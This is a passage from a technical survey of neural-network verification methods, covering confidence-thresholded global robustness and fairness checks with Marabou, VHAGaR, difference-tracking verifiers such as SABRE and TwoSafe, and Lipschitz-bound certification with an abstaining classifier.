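The preprint has a plus sign before log(n − 1), which cannot be right. If three classes have equal scores, each has a softmax value of 1/3, but the printed lower bound is 2/3. With a minus sign, the bound is exactly 1/3, and the paper's error calculation also matches the minus sign.

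The second step approximates the sigmoid curve by 35 straight segments. Athavale and colleagues choose the segments with the Remez algorithm, which minimizes the largest error, and set the maximum error δ to 0.005. Marabou has no "if" statement for selecting the correct segment, so they use minimums and maximums instead. The correct segment is the highest one to the left of zero, where the curve bends upwards, and the lowest one to the right, where it bends downwards.

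The total error depends on the number of classes. For the winning class, write α = e^(−margin). The gap between the two sigmoid bounds is then

(n − 2)α / ((1 + α)(1 + (n − 1)α))

This is largest when α = 1/√(n − 1). Substituting that value and adding the error from the straight segments gives

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

With two classes, softmax and the sigmoid are the same function, so the first term is zero and the total is 2δ = 0.01. With five classes, the first term is 3/9 and the total is about 0.34. The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues reports an error of up to 0.40 for the earlier tool with five classes.

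An error this large limits the confidence thresholds the method can certify. To certify a network above confidence τ, the method has to analyse the approximate network at τ minus the error, and the soundness theorem holds only if this lower confidence is above 0.5. With five classes, the lowest threshold it can certify is about 0.84. With ten classes, the error is 0.51, which leaves no threshold below 1. This is consistent with the 2024 paper's stated limit of two to five outputs.

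Most of this machinery is unnecessary when the threshold is fixed. By the upper bound, any input with a confidence above τ has a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), and a solver can handle that linear condition directly. The 2026 tool uses this condition. It covers every input with a confidence above τ, so it cannot produce a false proof, but it can also admit inputs below τ, which may lead to spurious counterexamples. With five classes and τ = 0.9, for example, inputs with a confidence as low as 0.69 can pass.

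Marabou also cannot express "the classes are different". Athavale and colleagues run a separate query for each class, in which that class has the highest score in the first copy but not in the second. The network is 2-safe, meaning it satisfies the property of pairs, only if all the queries are unsatisfiable.

### What the 2024 method proved

Athavale and colleagues tested the German Credit network for robustness at distances from 0.001 to 1 and thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. They found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large distances. Using binary search accurate to 0.05, they found the 0.75 threshold in 45 seconds.

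The paper describes this last result as holding for all input distances. If that includes distances that span the whole feature space, the result is vacuous, because no input can have a confidence above 0.75. Every pair of inputs would count as similar, so a single input above that threshold would mean that the network gives every input the same class. The counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both classes.

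The Adult, Law School and COMPAS networks passed at all thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less per query. But Adult and Law School have two classes, and for two classes a threshold of 0.5 leaves almost no room for a continuous feature to change the decision. The Adult network was also only 77% accurate. About 76% of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting a low income would do nearly as well.

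The fairness results were more mixed:

| Network | Protected attribute | Threshold | Solver's answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
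| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 minutes |

The German Credit proofs presumably compare people who match exactly on every other feature. If the proofs let continuous features differ even slightly, the chain argument from the previous section would mean that those features never affect the decision, but the robustness counterexamples show that they do.

The COMPAS network has three outputs, so its counterexamples may be spurious. Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on the ethnicity counterexample and found a confidence of 0.969. The pair therefore violates the property at any threshold below 0.969, but not at 0.99. The network is proved fair only for decisions it makes with confidence above 0.999, and its fairness between 0.969 and 0.999 is an open question. Its overall accuracy is 74%. For gender, the paper reports counterexamples at every confidence level.

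The proof for ethnicity took about 400 times as long as finding the counterexample at 0.99. A solver can stop at the first violation it finds, but it must rule out every case to prove that there are none.

In 2026 Athavale and colleagues tried the older tool on larger networks, with a two-hour limit and 32 GB of memory. By their count, its original evaluation had used networks with at most 15 ReLUs. For the one-sided condition, it verified the Law School network again in about two seconds. On a particle-physics network with 80 ReLUs and five classes, it returned spurious counterexamples at thresholds up to 0.9 and ran out of time at 0.99. It also ran out of time on ACAS Xu and ran out of memory on a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings.

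### Searching for the threshold itself

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen designed VHAGaR to compute the smallest safe margin by optimisation instead of testing one threshold after another. A mixed-integer solver cannot directly handle a condition that begins "for every input". They therefore reverse the problem and look for the most confident input that an alteration can still push out of its class c:

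maximise m, subject to: x has class c with a margin of at least m, x′ is a permitted alteration of x, and x′ does not have class c

The network is robust for every input with a margin above the largest such m. Each violation found by Gurobi, the commercial solver that VHAGaR uses, gives a lower bound on this value, and each group of cases it eliminates can reduce the upper bound. A user who stops the search early still knows that the network is robust above the upper bound and has violations at the lower bound.

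The product network doubles the number of zero-or-one variables, but the two copies usually have a lot in common. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a 4-by-4 image and an alteration that blackens the top-left pixel. The first layer has four neurons, each connected to only part of the image. Three are not connected to the blackened pixel, so their values are the same in both copies of the network, and each needs only one zero-or-one variable instead of two. The fourth has a positive weight for that pixel, so blackening it can only lower the neuron's value. If this neuron is on for the altered image, it must also be on for the original.

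VHAGaR carries such equalities and inequalities forward through the layers, using the signs of the weights. If this does not determine how two matching neurons compare, it can solve a smaller optimisation problem to check whether one is always at least as large as the other. When an alteration shifts the image, VHAGaR matches each neuron with the one in the shifted position. These dependencies follow from the alteration and the weights, so adding them does not exclude any genuine violation.

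VHAGaR also runs an attack to give the solver a good initial lower bound. Unlike ordinary attacks, which search for a harmful change to a given image, this one also adjusts the image itself, because any image could be the most confident one with a violation. It selects up to 10,000 starting images with a wide range of margins, from the dataset and from random noise. It then follows the network's gradients to raise each image's margin while pushing the altered version into the wrong class. The solver can ignore any case that cannot beat the best violation found. If a ReLU has the same setting in more than 95% of the violations, VHAGaR passes that setting to the solver as a starting guess, which can affect the solver's speed but not the correctness of its result.

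### What VHAGaR found

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested six image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons and allowed three hours for each pair of classes. They compared VHAGaR with Marabou, which they extended with a binary search over thresholds. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster.

The paper does not state a unit for these gaps, but its tables give the bounds as percentages of the highest margin that any input can reach for the class. An upper bound above 100% is therefore uninformative, since no input has a margin that large. All of Marabou's average upper bounds in the main results are above 100%. Its search found violations, but on average it could not establish a useful margin above which the network was safe.

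Most of VHAGaR's speed comes from the dependencies. It was 1.7 times slower without the attack and 78.6 times slower without both the attack and the dependencies. In one test, the alteration was a 3-by-3 black square in the middle of a handwritten digit. VHAGaR found the exact threshold, 9% of the highest possible margin, in under a minute. When the plain mixed-integer version reached its three-hour limit, it had only narrowed the threshold to between 4% and 24%.

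The table shows some of the thresholds, averaged over pairs of classes. The fourth column gives the highest margin of any image in the dataset on the same scale.

| Network | Alteration | Smallest safe margin | Highest margin in dataset | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 550 neurons | 5-by-5 black square in the corner | 9% | 30% | 0.8 minutes |
| Digits, 550 neurons | Rotation by 10° | 80–81% | 30% | 1.6 minutes |
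| Digits, 550 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 minutes |
| Digits, 2,077 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 minutes |
| Digits, 100 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 0.4 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | 5-by-5 black square in the corner | 15–18% | 43% | 26 minutes |

The bound for rotation is accurate to within one percentage point, but no image in the dataset comes close to the margin it requires. The guarantee against the black square in the corner is more useful, because the most confident real digits have margins well above 9%. Across all the experiments, VHAGaR's upper bound averaged 0.9 times the highest margin in the dataset, so a typical guarantee covers only the most confident real images. The violations that set these thresholds may be meaningless noise, since VHAGaR considers every combination of pixel values.

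The thresholds also differ by type of misclassification. With a 5-by-5 black square in the middle of the image, the 550-neuron network never changes a "5" to a "4" if the margin is above 2, but ruling out a change to "0" requires a margin above 13. A developer concerned with only one of these errors can therefore get a much stronger guarantee than the overall threshold suggests.

Small changes to every pixel are hard for VHAGaR because they provide few dependencies. Each pixel can become lighter or darker, so it is rarely clear which copy of a neuron has the higher value. The number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. For the same alteration, VHAGaR settled the 2,077-neuron network in five minutes but left a wide gap for the 550-neuron one. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, verification in general starts to become difficult at a few million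 neurons, far more than either network has.

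## Bounding how far two runs can drift apart

VHAGaR gains most of its speed from knowing which copy of a neuron has the higher value. Another family of verifiers needs only a bound on how far apart the two values can be, which it computes for each pair of matching neurons, one layer at a time. These bounds are over-approximations, so they can prove a property but not refute it.

### Why subtracting two ranges loses the link

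The small network from the first section computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The case analysis in the previous section showed that its output never changes by more than 0.2 when each input changes by up to 0.1.

Suppose a verifier instead computes the range of outputs for each copy and subtracts one range from the other. Even with the exact range, 0 to 2, it can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 2. Subtraction treats the copies as unrelated, as if one could receive (0, 0) while the other receives (1, 1). The calculation doesn't use the tolerance of 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.001 would give the same answer.

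Tracking Δ, the second copy's value minus the first's, keeps the input tolerance in the calculation. At each input, Δ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Both copies have the same weights and constants, so the constants cancel and the Δ of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the incoming Δs. This gives a Δ between −0.2 and 0.2 for each hidden neuron. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each neuron contributes at most 0.2 and the output changes by at most 0.4. This bound is twice the true maximum change, but five times tighter than the one from subtracting the exact ranges.

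The method comes from the slightly different problem of showing that two networks, such as an original and its compressed version, behave alike on the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) moves through both networks in lock-step and passes the differences from layer to layer. In an example from a follow-up, *NeuroDiff* (2020), bounding each network separately puts the difference between −21.83 and 21.12, while the lock-step method puts it between −3.11 and 2.56. The separate bounds are looser because approximation errors grow at every neuron, and subtracting only at the end combines the accumulated errors of both networks.

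### How a difference passes through a ReLU

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is y in the first copy and y + Δ in the second. The difference after the ReLU is

D = ReLU(y + Δ) − ReLU(y)

If the neuron is on in both copies, D equals Δ. If it is off in both, D is 0. If it is on in only one, D lies in between. So D lies between 0 and Δ, whatever y is. On a graph of D against Δ, the possible points fill two triangles that touch at the origin.

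A linear program cannot describe a bow tie, because a straight line from one triangle to the other can leave the shape. The verifier therefore encloses both triangles between two lines. Let Δ range from l to u, with l < 0 < u. The upper line must pass above the corners (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line must pass below (l, l) and (u, 0). The tightest lines go straight through these corners:

l(u − Δ)/(u − l) ≤ D ≤ u(Δ − l)/(u − l)

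If Δ cannot change sign, there is only one triangle. The constraint is 0 ≤ D ≤ Δ when Δ cannot be negative, and Δ ≤ D ≤ 0 when Δ cannot be positive.

The enclosure adds some impossible points. When Δ is 0, D must be 0, but with l = −0.2 and u = 0.2 the lines allow anything from −0.1 to 0.1. The lines still give tighter bounds than plain ranges because they preserve how D depends on the inputs. In the example, let the inputs change by d₁ and d₂. The first neuron is always on, so it contributes d₁ + d₂. The second contributes at most 0.5(d₁ − d₂) + 0.1. The total is at most 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.1, which cannot exceed 0.3. This improves on 0.4 but is too loose to prove the limit of 0.25 that the exact method proved.

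### The interleaved encoding

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) applies this relaxation to the form of global robustness that limits how far a score can move. Earlier encodings linked the two copies only at their inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues also link them at every hidden neuron, by adding a variable for the difference between the copies. In their example, a network with two hidden neurons, the output can change by at most 0.2. With the copies linked only at the inputs and outputs, their two relaxation techniques bound the change at 1.5 and 2.85. With the interleaved encoding, the bounds tighten to 0.3 and 0.275.

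The algorithm works forward through the network. For each neuron, it solves a small optimisation problem covering only the last two or three layers up to that neuron. This gives one range for the neuron's value and another for the difference in that value between the two runs. The algorithm uses these ranges as the starting point for later layers. It can also treat a limited number of neurons exactly, choosing those where the relaxation could cause the largest error.

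On networks that predict cars' fuel consumption, the certified limits were 13% to 40% above the exact ones. With 32 hidden neurons, the approximate algorithm took 5 seconds, compared with 74 seconds for mixed-integer programming and over 24 hours for Reluplex, the SMT solver that later became part of Marabou. With 64 neurons, the approximate algorithm took 50 seconds, and neither exact method finished within a day.

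The largest network, a digit classifier with 5,824 hidden neurons, took 3.5 hours. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, Wang and colleagues certified that one of its scores moves by at most 1.52 and another by at most 1.18. Attacks on the images in the dataset moved these scores by 0.52 and 0.41, so the true limits lie between those values and the certified bounds. Although loose, the bounds guarantee that no permitted change can reverse the order of these two classes when one leads the other by more than 2.7.

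Wang and colleagues also used a certified limit in a larger safety argument. In a simulated cruise-control system, a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a small camera image, and the controller is safe if the estimate is off by no more than 0.14. Image changes of up to 2/255 are certified to shift the estimate by at most 0.0568. Adding 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error gives 0.1298, which is below 0.14. However, the 0.0730 is the largest error measured on a dataset and has not been proved to hold for other images, which weakens the argument. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks of up to 2/255, the error stayed within 0.14. When the attacks were five times as strong, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

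### RaVeN and SABRE

RaVeN, a 2024 verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, combines the bow-tie relaxation with information about each copy separately. If a neuron is always off in both copies, its outputs are identical, however far apart its inputs are. If it is always on in both, the difference passes through unchanged. RaVeN distinguishes nine such combinations and uses the tightest available rule for each. It makes a single pass through the network, so it cannot tighten a bound that turns out to be too loose.

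*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* presents SABRE, which starts from RaVeN's bounds and adds branch and bound. SABRE splits a problem by whether a difference is positive or negative, rather than by whether one neuron is on or off, as ordinary branch and bound does. In each half, only one triangle of the bow tie remains, without the impossible points around it.

In the running example, one such split is enough to prove the limit of 0.25. If d₁ ≥ d₂, the second neuron contributes between 0 and d₁ − d₂, so the output changes by an amount between d₁ + d₂ and 2d₁. If d₁ ≤ d₂, the same two limits apply in the opposite order. Neither can exceed 0.2 in size, so these two cases give the exact answer, while the exact method needed four. In the SABRE paper's own small example, splitting on a single neuron bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, and splitting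 on the sign of a difference raises the lower limit to −0.067.

A large network has thousands of differences to split on. SABRE estimates how much each split would tighten the final bound, using the dual of its linear program, a companion problem in which every neuron contributes a separate term to the bound. When it chose splits at random, SABRE solved 9 traffic-sign problems that RaVeN had not, and when it used the estimates, it solved 33.

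The developers tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. The table counts what each kind of splitting added after RaVeN had run. The column for on/off splitting covers two variants.

| Dataset and neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by on/off splitting | Unsolved by RaVeN and SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9–12 | 121 |
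| Digits, 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23–27 | 71 |
| Digits, 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6–8 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28–31 | 125 |
| Traffic signs, 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23–24 | 75 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 93–98 | 498 |

SABRE's advantage also grew with the number of inputs that could vary. In a separate test on 45 problems, each of the three methods solved about 40 when an eighth of the inputs could vary. When all the inputs could vary, SABRE solved 24 and the others solved 15 and 17.

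CIFAR-10 is the exception, mainly because of the results at its smallest tolerance, 1/256, where on/off splitting solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5. At 3/256, on/off splitting solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. The developers found that this network has many more neurons that could be either on or off. When the differences between the two runs are small, removing half of a small bow tie helps little, and the uncertainty about each neuron's own state matters more.

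The image problems are much less global than the property's name suggests. Both inputs must stay within a box around a chosen seed image, where no pixel differs from the seed by more than 12/256, or about 5% of its range. The property covers every pair in that box, which is more than local robustness requires, but the proofs don't apply to images outside it. The ACAS Xu problems use wider regions taken from the original benchmark.

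SABRE is also incomplete, even with unlimited time. When Δ is known to be positive, D can still lie anywhere between 0 and Δ, depending on whether the neuron is on in each copy. Consider a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate neurons, for x between −1 and 1. Its output is always 0, but if x rises by 0.1, the sign constraints allow the first neuron to rise by 0.1 while the second stays the same, and no signs are left to split on. Splitting on whether the neurons are on or off in both copies would resolve this case. The developers argue that hard problems usually have more signs than a tool can work through within its time limit, and they leave combining the two kinds of split to future work.

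### Zonotopes

TwoSafe, the 2026 tool by Athavale and colleagues, represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and a list of vectors, and it contains every point you can reach by starting at the centre and adding each vector multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Squares and diamonds are simple examples.

For the small network, the inputs become x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ vary independently between −1 and 1. Weighted sums of such expressions are exact:

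first neuron: 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂
second neuron before its ReLU: 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂

The first neuron is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. The second ranges from −1 to 1, so its ReLU needs an approximation. The standard rule scales the expression down, here by half, and adds a new symbol e₃ for the error:

second neuron after its ReLU: 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

The sum of the two neurons is 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which ranges from 0 to 2.5. Adding plain ranges gave 0 to 3. The zonotope is tighter because e₂ appears in both neurons with opposite signs and partly cancels. Athavale and colleagues report 0 to 3 for this example because they use an error term twice as large as the rule requires, which keeps the bound sound but makes it looser than necessary.

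Two separate zonotopes have the same weakness as two separate ranges. Each copy gets its own error symbol, and the two symbols do not cancel. Even if both copies receive identical inputs, subtracting their zonotopes leaves a difference of up to 0.5. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) solved this by adding a third zonotope for the difference and updating it alongside the other two. With identical inputs, the third zonotope starts at 0 and stays there.

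### Describing two nearby inputs

Teuber and colleagues compared two networks on the same input, whereas global robustness compares one network on two inputs, which makes the starting zonotopes surprisingly hard to choose. Athavale and colleagues illustrate several failed attempts with an example that has a single input x between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1.

One attempt gives both copies the expression 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and describes their difference separately as 0.1e₂. Subtracting the two copies always gives 0, so both descriptions hold only when the inputs are identical. The tool would therefore miss pairs such as 0 and 0.1 and could report a false property as proved.

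Independent expressions, 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and 0.5 + 0.5e₂, avoid that mistake, but subtracting them gives a difference of up to 1, ten times the tolerance. Giving the difference its own symbol, 0.1e₃, restores the right size but no longer records how the difference depends on the two inputs. This makes later steps less precise, because they combine the difference with the copies' own values.

A third option keeps 0.5 + 0.5e₁ for the first copy and adds 0.1e₂ for the second. The second input then ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so the tool may report violations at inputs the model never accepts. Shrinking the shared term to 0.4e₁ keeps the second input within bounds but restricts the first to between 0.1 and 0.9, which again omits genuine pairs.

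The encoding that works divides the tolerance between the copies:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂
x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃
x − x′ = 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃

The shared symbol e₁ selects a point between 0.05 and 0.95, and each input lies within 0.05 of that point. Each input can take any value from 0 to 1, but the two never differ by more than 0.1. For example, setting e₁ and e₂ to −1 and e₃ to 1 gives the pair 0 and 0.1. Athavale and colleagues call the result a differential halo zonotope, after the halo of reachable inputs around each shared point. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that it contains every permitted pair and no others.

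### Splitting without losing pairs

When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the problem in two and tries again. Cutting the input box in half and checking each half for both copies would be unsound, because it would miss violations between inputs on opposite sides of the cut. If the cut is at 0.5, for example, the inputs 0.48 and 0.53 are within the tolerance of 0.1, but neither half contains both.

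TwoSafe splits the range of a symbol instead. When e₁ runs from −1 to 0, both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55, and when it runs from 0 to 1, they lie between 0.45 and 1. These two input intervals overlap by 0.1, and every permitted pair falls entirely within at least one of them.

After each pass through the network, TwoSafe sets up a linear program for every ordered pair of different classes. Its constraints are that the first copy outputs one class and the second copy the other, with the required confidence and within the bounds on their difference. If no program has a solution, that part of the input space is safe. If one does, TwoSafe runs the real network on the candidate pair and splits that part further if the violation is spurious.

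The confidence threshold makes the difference bound much more useful. Suppose the lead of class A over class B can shrink by at most 1.5 between the runs. At τ = 0.9, a confident input has a lead of at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so A still leads by at least 0.7 in the second run. Without a threshold, the lead could start close to zero, and the same bound could not rule out B overtaking A. Teuber and colleagues identified this effect when they found that tracking differences helped them prove that two networks always choose the same class only if they required the first network to be confident.

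### What TwoSafe verified

Athavale and colleagues ran TwoSafe on the same networks as the older Marabou-based tool, with the same limits of two hours and 32 GB. The table covers the one-sided condition, which requires confidence at one input, and the two-sided condition, which requires it at both.

| Network | ε | One-sided condition | Two-sided condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School, 7 ReLUs | 0.001 and 0.1 | Proved at τ = 0.6 in 1–2 seconds | Proved at 0.6 in 2 seconds |
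| Particle physics, 80 ReLUs | 0.001 | Proved at 0.9 and 0.99 in 1–2 seconds; timeouts at 0.6–0.8 | Proved at 0.8–0.99 in 5–58 seconds; timeouts at 0.6 and 0.7 |
| ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | 0.001 | Proved at 0.7 in 6,742 seconds and at 0.99 in 182; timeout at 0.6 | Proved at 0.6 in 6,914 seconds, at 0.7 in 6,355 and at 0.99 in 146 |
| Human activity, 500 ReLUs | 0.001 | Proved at 0.6–0.99 in 1–2 seconds | Proved at 0.6–0.99 in 6–12 seconds |
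| Human activity, 500 ReLUs | 0.01 | Proved at 0.99 in 2.5 seconds; timeouts at 0.8 and 0.9; out of memory at 0.6 and 0.7 | Proved at 0.9 and 0.99 in 7–11 seconds; timeouts at 0.7 and 0.8; counterexample at 0.6 |

TwoSafe verified the human-activity network, which has 561 inputs, over the entire normalised input space without any splits. The tolerances are small, though. Each sensor value runs from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.001 is 0.05% of its range. At an ε of 0.01, most of the one-sided queries ran out of time or memory.

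The counterexample at τ = 0.6 also violates the stricter one-sided condition, although TwoSafe ran out of memory on that query.

ACAS Xu was much harder. For the two-sided condition, TwoSafe needed 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6. The proofs cover only part of the input space, since three of the five inputs vary over widths of 0.05 to 0.08. The tool found no input in that region that reaches the required confidence.

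With the two-sided condition, as with the one-sided one, the older tool returned spurious counterexamples on the particle-physics network, this time within three seconds. It also returned them in about five seconds on ACAS Xu at 0.6 and 0.7, where TwoSafe found proofs. A user who trusted these answers would have rejected networks that satisfy the property.

### Why the largest network was the easiest

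The human-activity network has more neurons and far more inputs than the particle-physics one, yet TwoSafe verified it at thresholds where verification of the smaller network timed out. This may be partly because the human-activity network was the only one in the experiments trained with L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and drives many of them to zero.

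That sum also limits how far two runs can drift apart. If no input changes by more than ε, a neuron's weighted sum changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For a neuron with 561 weights of 0.1, the limit is 56.1ε. If training leaves only 30 of these weights and sets the rest to zero, the limit falls to 3ε. Smaller weights also narrow the range of each neuron's value, so more neurons may always be on or always be off, and these need no approximation.

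Work on related problems supports this explanation. According to *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), combining L1 regularisation with the removal of small weights made local robustness proofs much faster and extended them to a much larger share of images, without reducing test accuracy. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) also trains with an L1 penalty, but to reduce the error from replacing activation functions with polynomials.

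The effect has not been measured for global robustness. Athavale and colleagues did not train a version of the human-activity network without the penalty, and the networks they compared also differ in other ways. Depth is one likely factor. ACAS Xu has six hidden layers, and approximation errors carry over from each layer to the next, whereas the human-activity network appears to have its 500 neurons in a single wide layer.

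## Lipschitz bounds that cover every input at once

The verifiers described so far can take hours to analyse a finished network. A much faster method computes an upper limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change anywhere in the feature space. A program can then check each new prediction with one multiplication per rival class. The limit is useful only if developers train the network to keep it small.

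### From a margin to a safe distance

Let j be the class with the highest score at x, and let i be any other class. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for the gap between their scores if, for all inputs x and x′:

|(fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x)) − (fⱼ(x′) − fᵢ(x′))| ≤ L·|x − x′|

Distance here is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the features. If the gap at x is m, the input must move by at least m/L before the gap can reach zero. With m = 3 and L = 2, no change smaller than 1.5 can put class i ahead.

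Each pair of classes can have its own Lipschitz constant, so the runner-up does not always determine the safe distance. If a third class scores 4 below the top class and the constant for that pair is 4, the safe distance falls to 4/4 = 1.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness if L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant was certified safe to a distance of 0.24. Such a certificate shows only that the decision is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the certified distance.

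### Multiplying the layers' norms

The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. For the gap between two classes' scores, the length of the difference between their rows of output weights replaces the last layer's spectral norm. The calculation uses only the weights, so the bound holds for every input.

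In the small network from the first section, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the first layer stretches every change by exactly √2 and the output layer stretches changes by at most √2. Multiplying these gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, which is exact because the output equals 2x₁ when both inputs are between 0 and 1 and x₁ is greater than x₂.

The product can also be far too high. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, so its true constant is 0. Its first layer turns a change of t into the pair (t, t), which is √2 times as long. Its output weights, 1 and −1, can also stretch a change by √2, so the product is again 2. But they stretch a change that much only in a direction that the first layer never produces. In general, the product is too high when the changes that one layer stretches most don't come out in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the error can grow with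 every layer.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues obtained a product above ten million. With that constant, even a margin of 10 certifies only changes smaller than a millionth. Searches near the test images gave local constants averaging about 96, which suggests that the global figure is almost useless for describing how the network behaves on real photographs.

### A classifier that abstains

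Leino and colleagues made the bound useful by building it into their model's "abstain" class, which gets the score

the largest value of fᵢ(x) + Lε over all classes i other than j

where L is the constant for classes i and j. The model answers j only if fⱼ(x) is higher than this score, which means that j leads every other class by more than Lε.

The resulting classifier is globally robust by construction. Suppose it answers A at x and B at x′. Then A's score is more than Lε above B's at x and more than Lε below it at x′. The gap has changed by more than 2Lε, so x and x′ must be more than 2ε apart. Abstaining when a lead is at most Lε/2 is therefore enough to guarantee that inputs within ε of each other never get different answers. With L = 1 and ε = 1.5, as in the one-input classifier used earlier to compare definitions, this gives the same abstention band, |x| ≤ 0.75.

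Abstaining between classes also breaks the chain of small steps that would otherwise force the model to give every input the same class. A small change can still turn an answer into an abstention. Only a lead above 2Lε guarantees that the model will give the same class after any change of up to ε.

The proof of global robustness is complete before any input arrives, but it doesn't show which inputs will get an answer. The program decides that for each new input by comparing the leads with the thresholds. A model with a Lipschitz constant of ten million would pass the global test but abstain on nearly every input, so the abstention rate measures the share of answers lost to the guarantee.

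Training can tighten the product bound. Leino and colleagues treat "abstain" as a wrong answer for every training example, which penalises the network for being steeper than necessary. On CIFAR-10 this brought the bound down to 15.8. A search found that the true Lipschitz constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was at most about 44% too high. Using 11.0 instead would have raised the share of images both correctly classified and certified from 58% to 64%.

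The table shows their results. The attack column counts images that the network still classified correctly after a gradient-based attack.

| Images | ε | Correct without abstaining | Correct under attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST digits | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.141 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

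On CIFAR-10, the model withholds correct answers amounting to 18.6 percentage points of accuracy. For 7.8 of those points, the attack changed the predicted class, so withholding the answer was justified. For the other 10.8, either the attack missed a violation or the bound is too loose.

A separate constant for the neighbourhood of each input would be tighter, but a program would have to recompute it for every new input. Leino and colleagues prove that a global constant doesn't have to certify fewer points. For any finite set of points that one network can certify with local constants, some other classifier gives the same answers on those points and certifies them all with a single global constant. The classifier in their proof assigns each input the class of the nearest point in the set, so the theorem doesn't show that training will find a network that also works well on new data. Their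 experiments are better evidence, because the global method certified about seven percentage points more of CIFAR-10 than the best earlier method, which used local constants, and processed all 10,000 test images in 0.4 seconds instead of 5.8.

### A certifier with verified code

The argument above proves that the method is sound, but not that a program carries it out correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the original program:

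- It could underestimate the constant for layers with small weights, because it added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length to avoid dividing by zero.
- It certified any output in which all the scores were equal, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary.
- Rounding could reduce the constant to 0 when the weights were tiny, and the program then certified every output at every distance.

To exploit the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's decisions essentially unchanged. The program then reported 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58, but attacks found violations for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

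The original program's design can also make safe distances too long. It estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The matrix stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too low.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, so stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further square roots to undo the multiplications. For the first layer of the small network, the successive estimates are 2, 1.682, 1.542 and 1.477, and the true norm is √2, or about 1.414.

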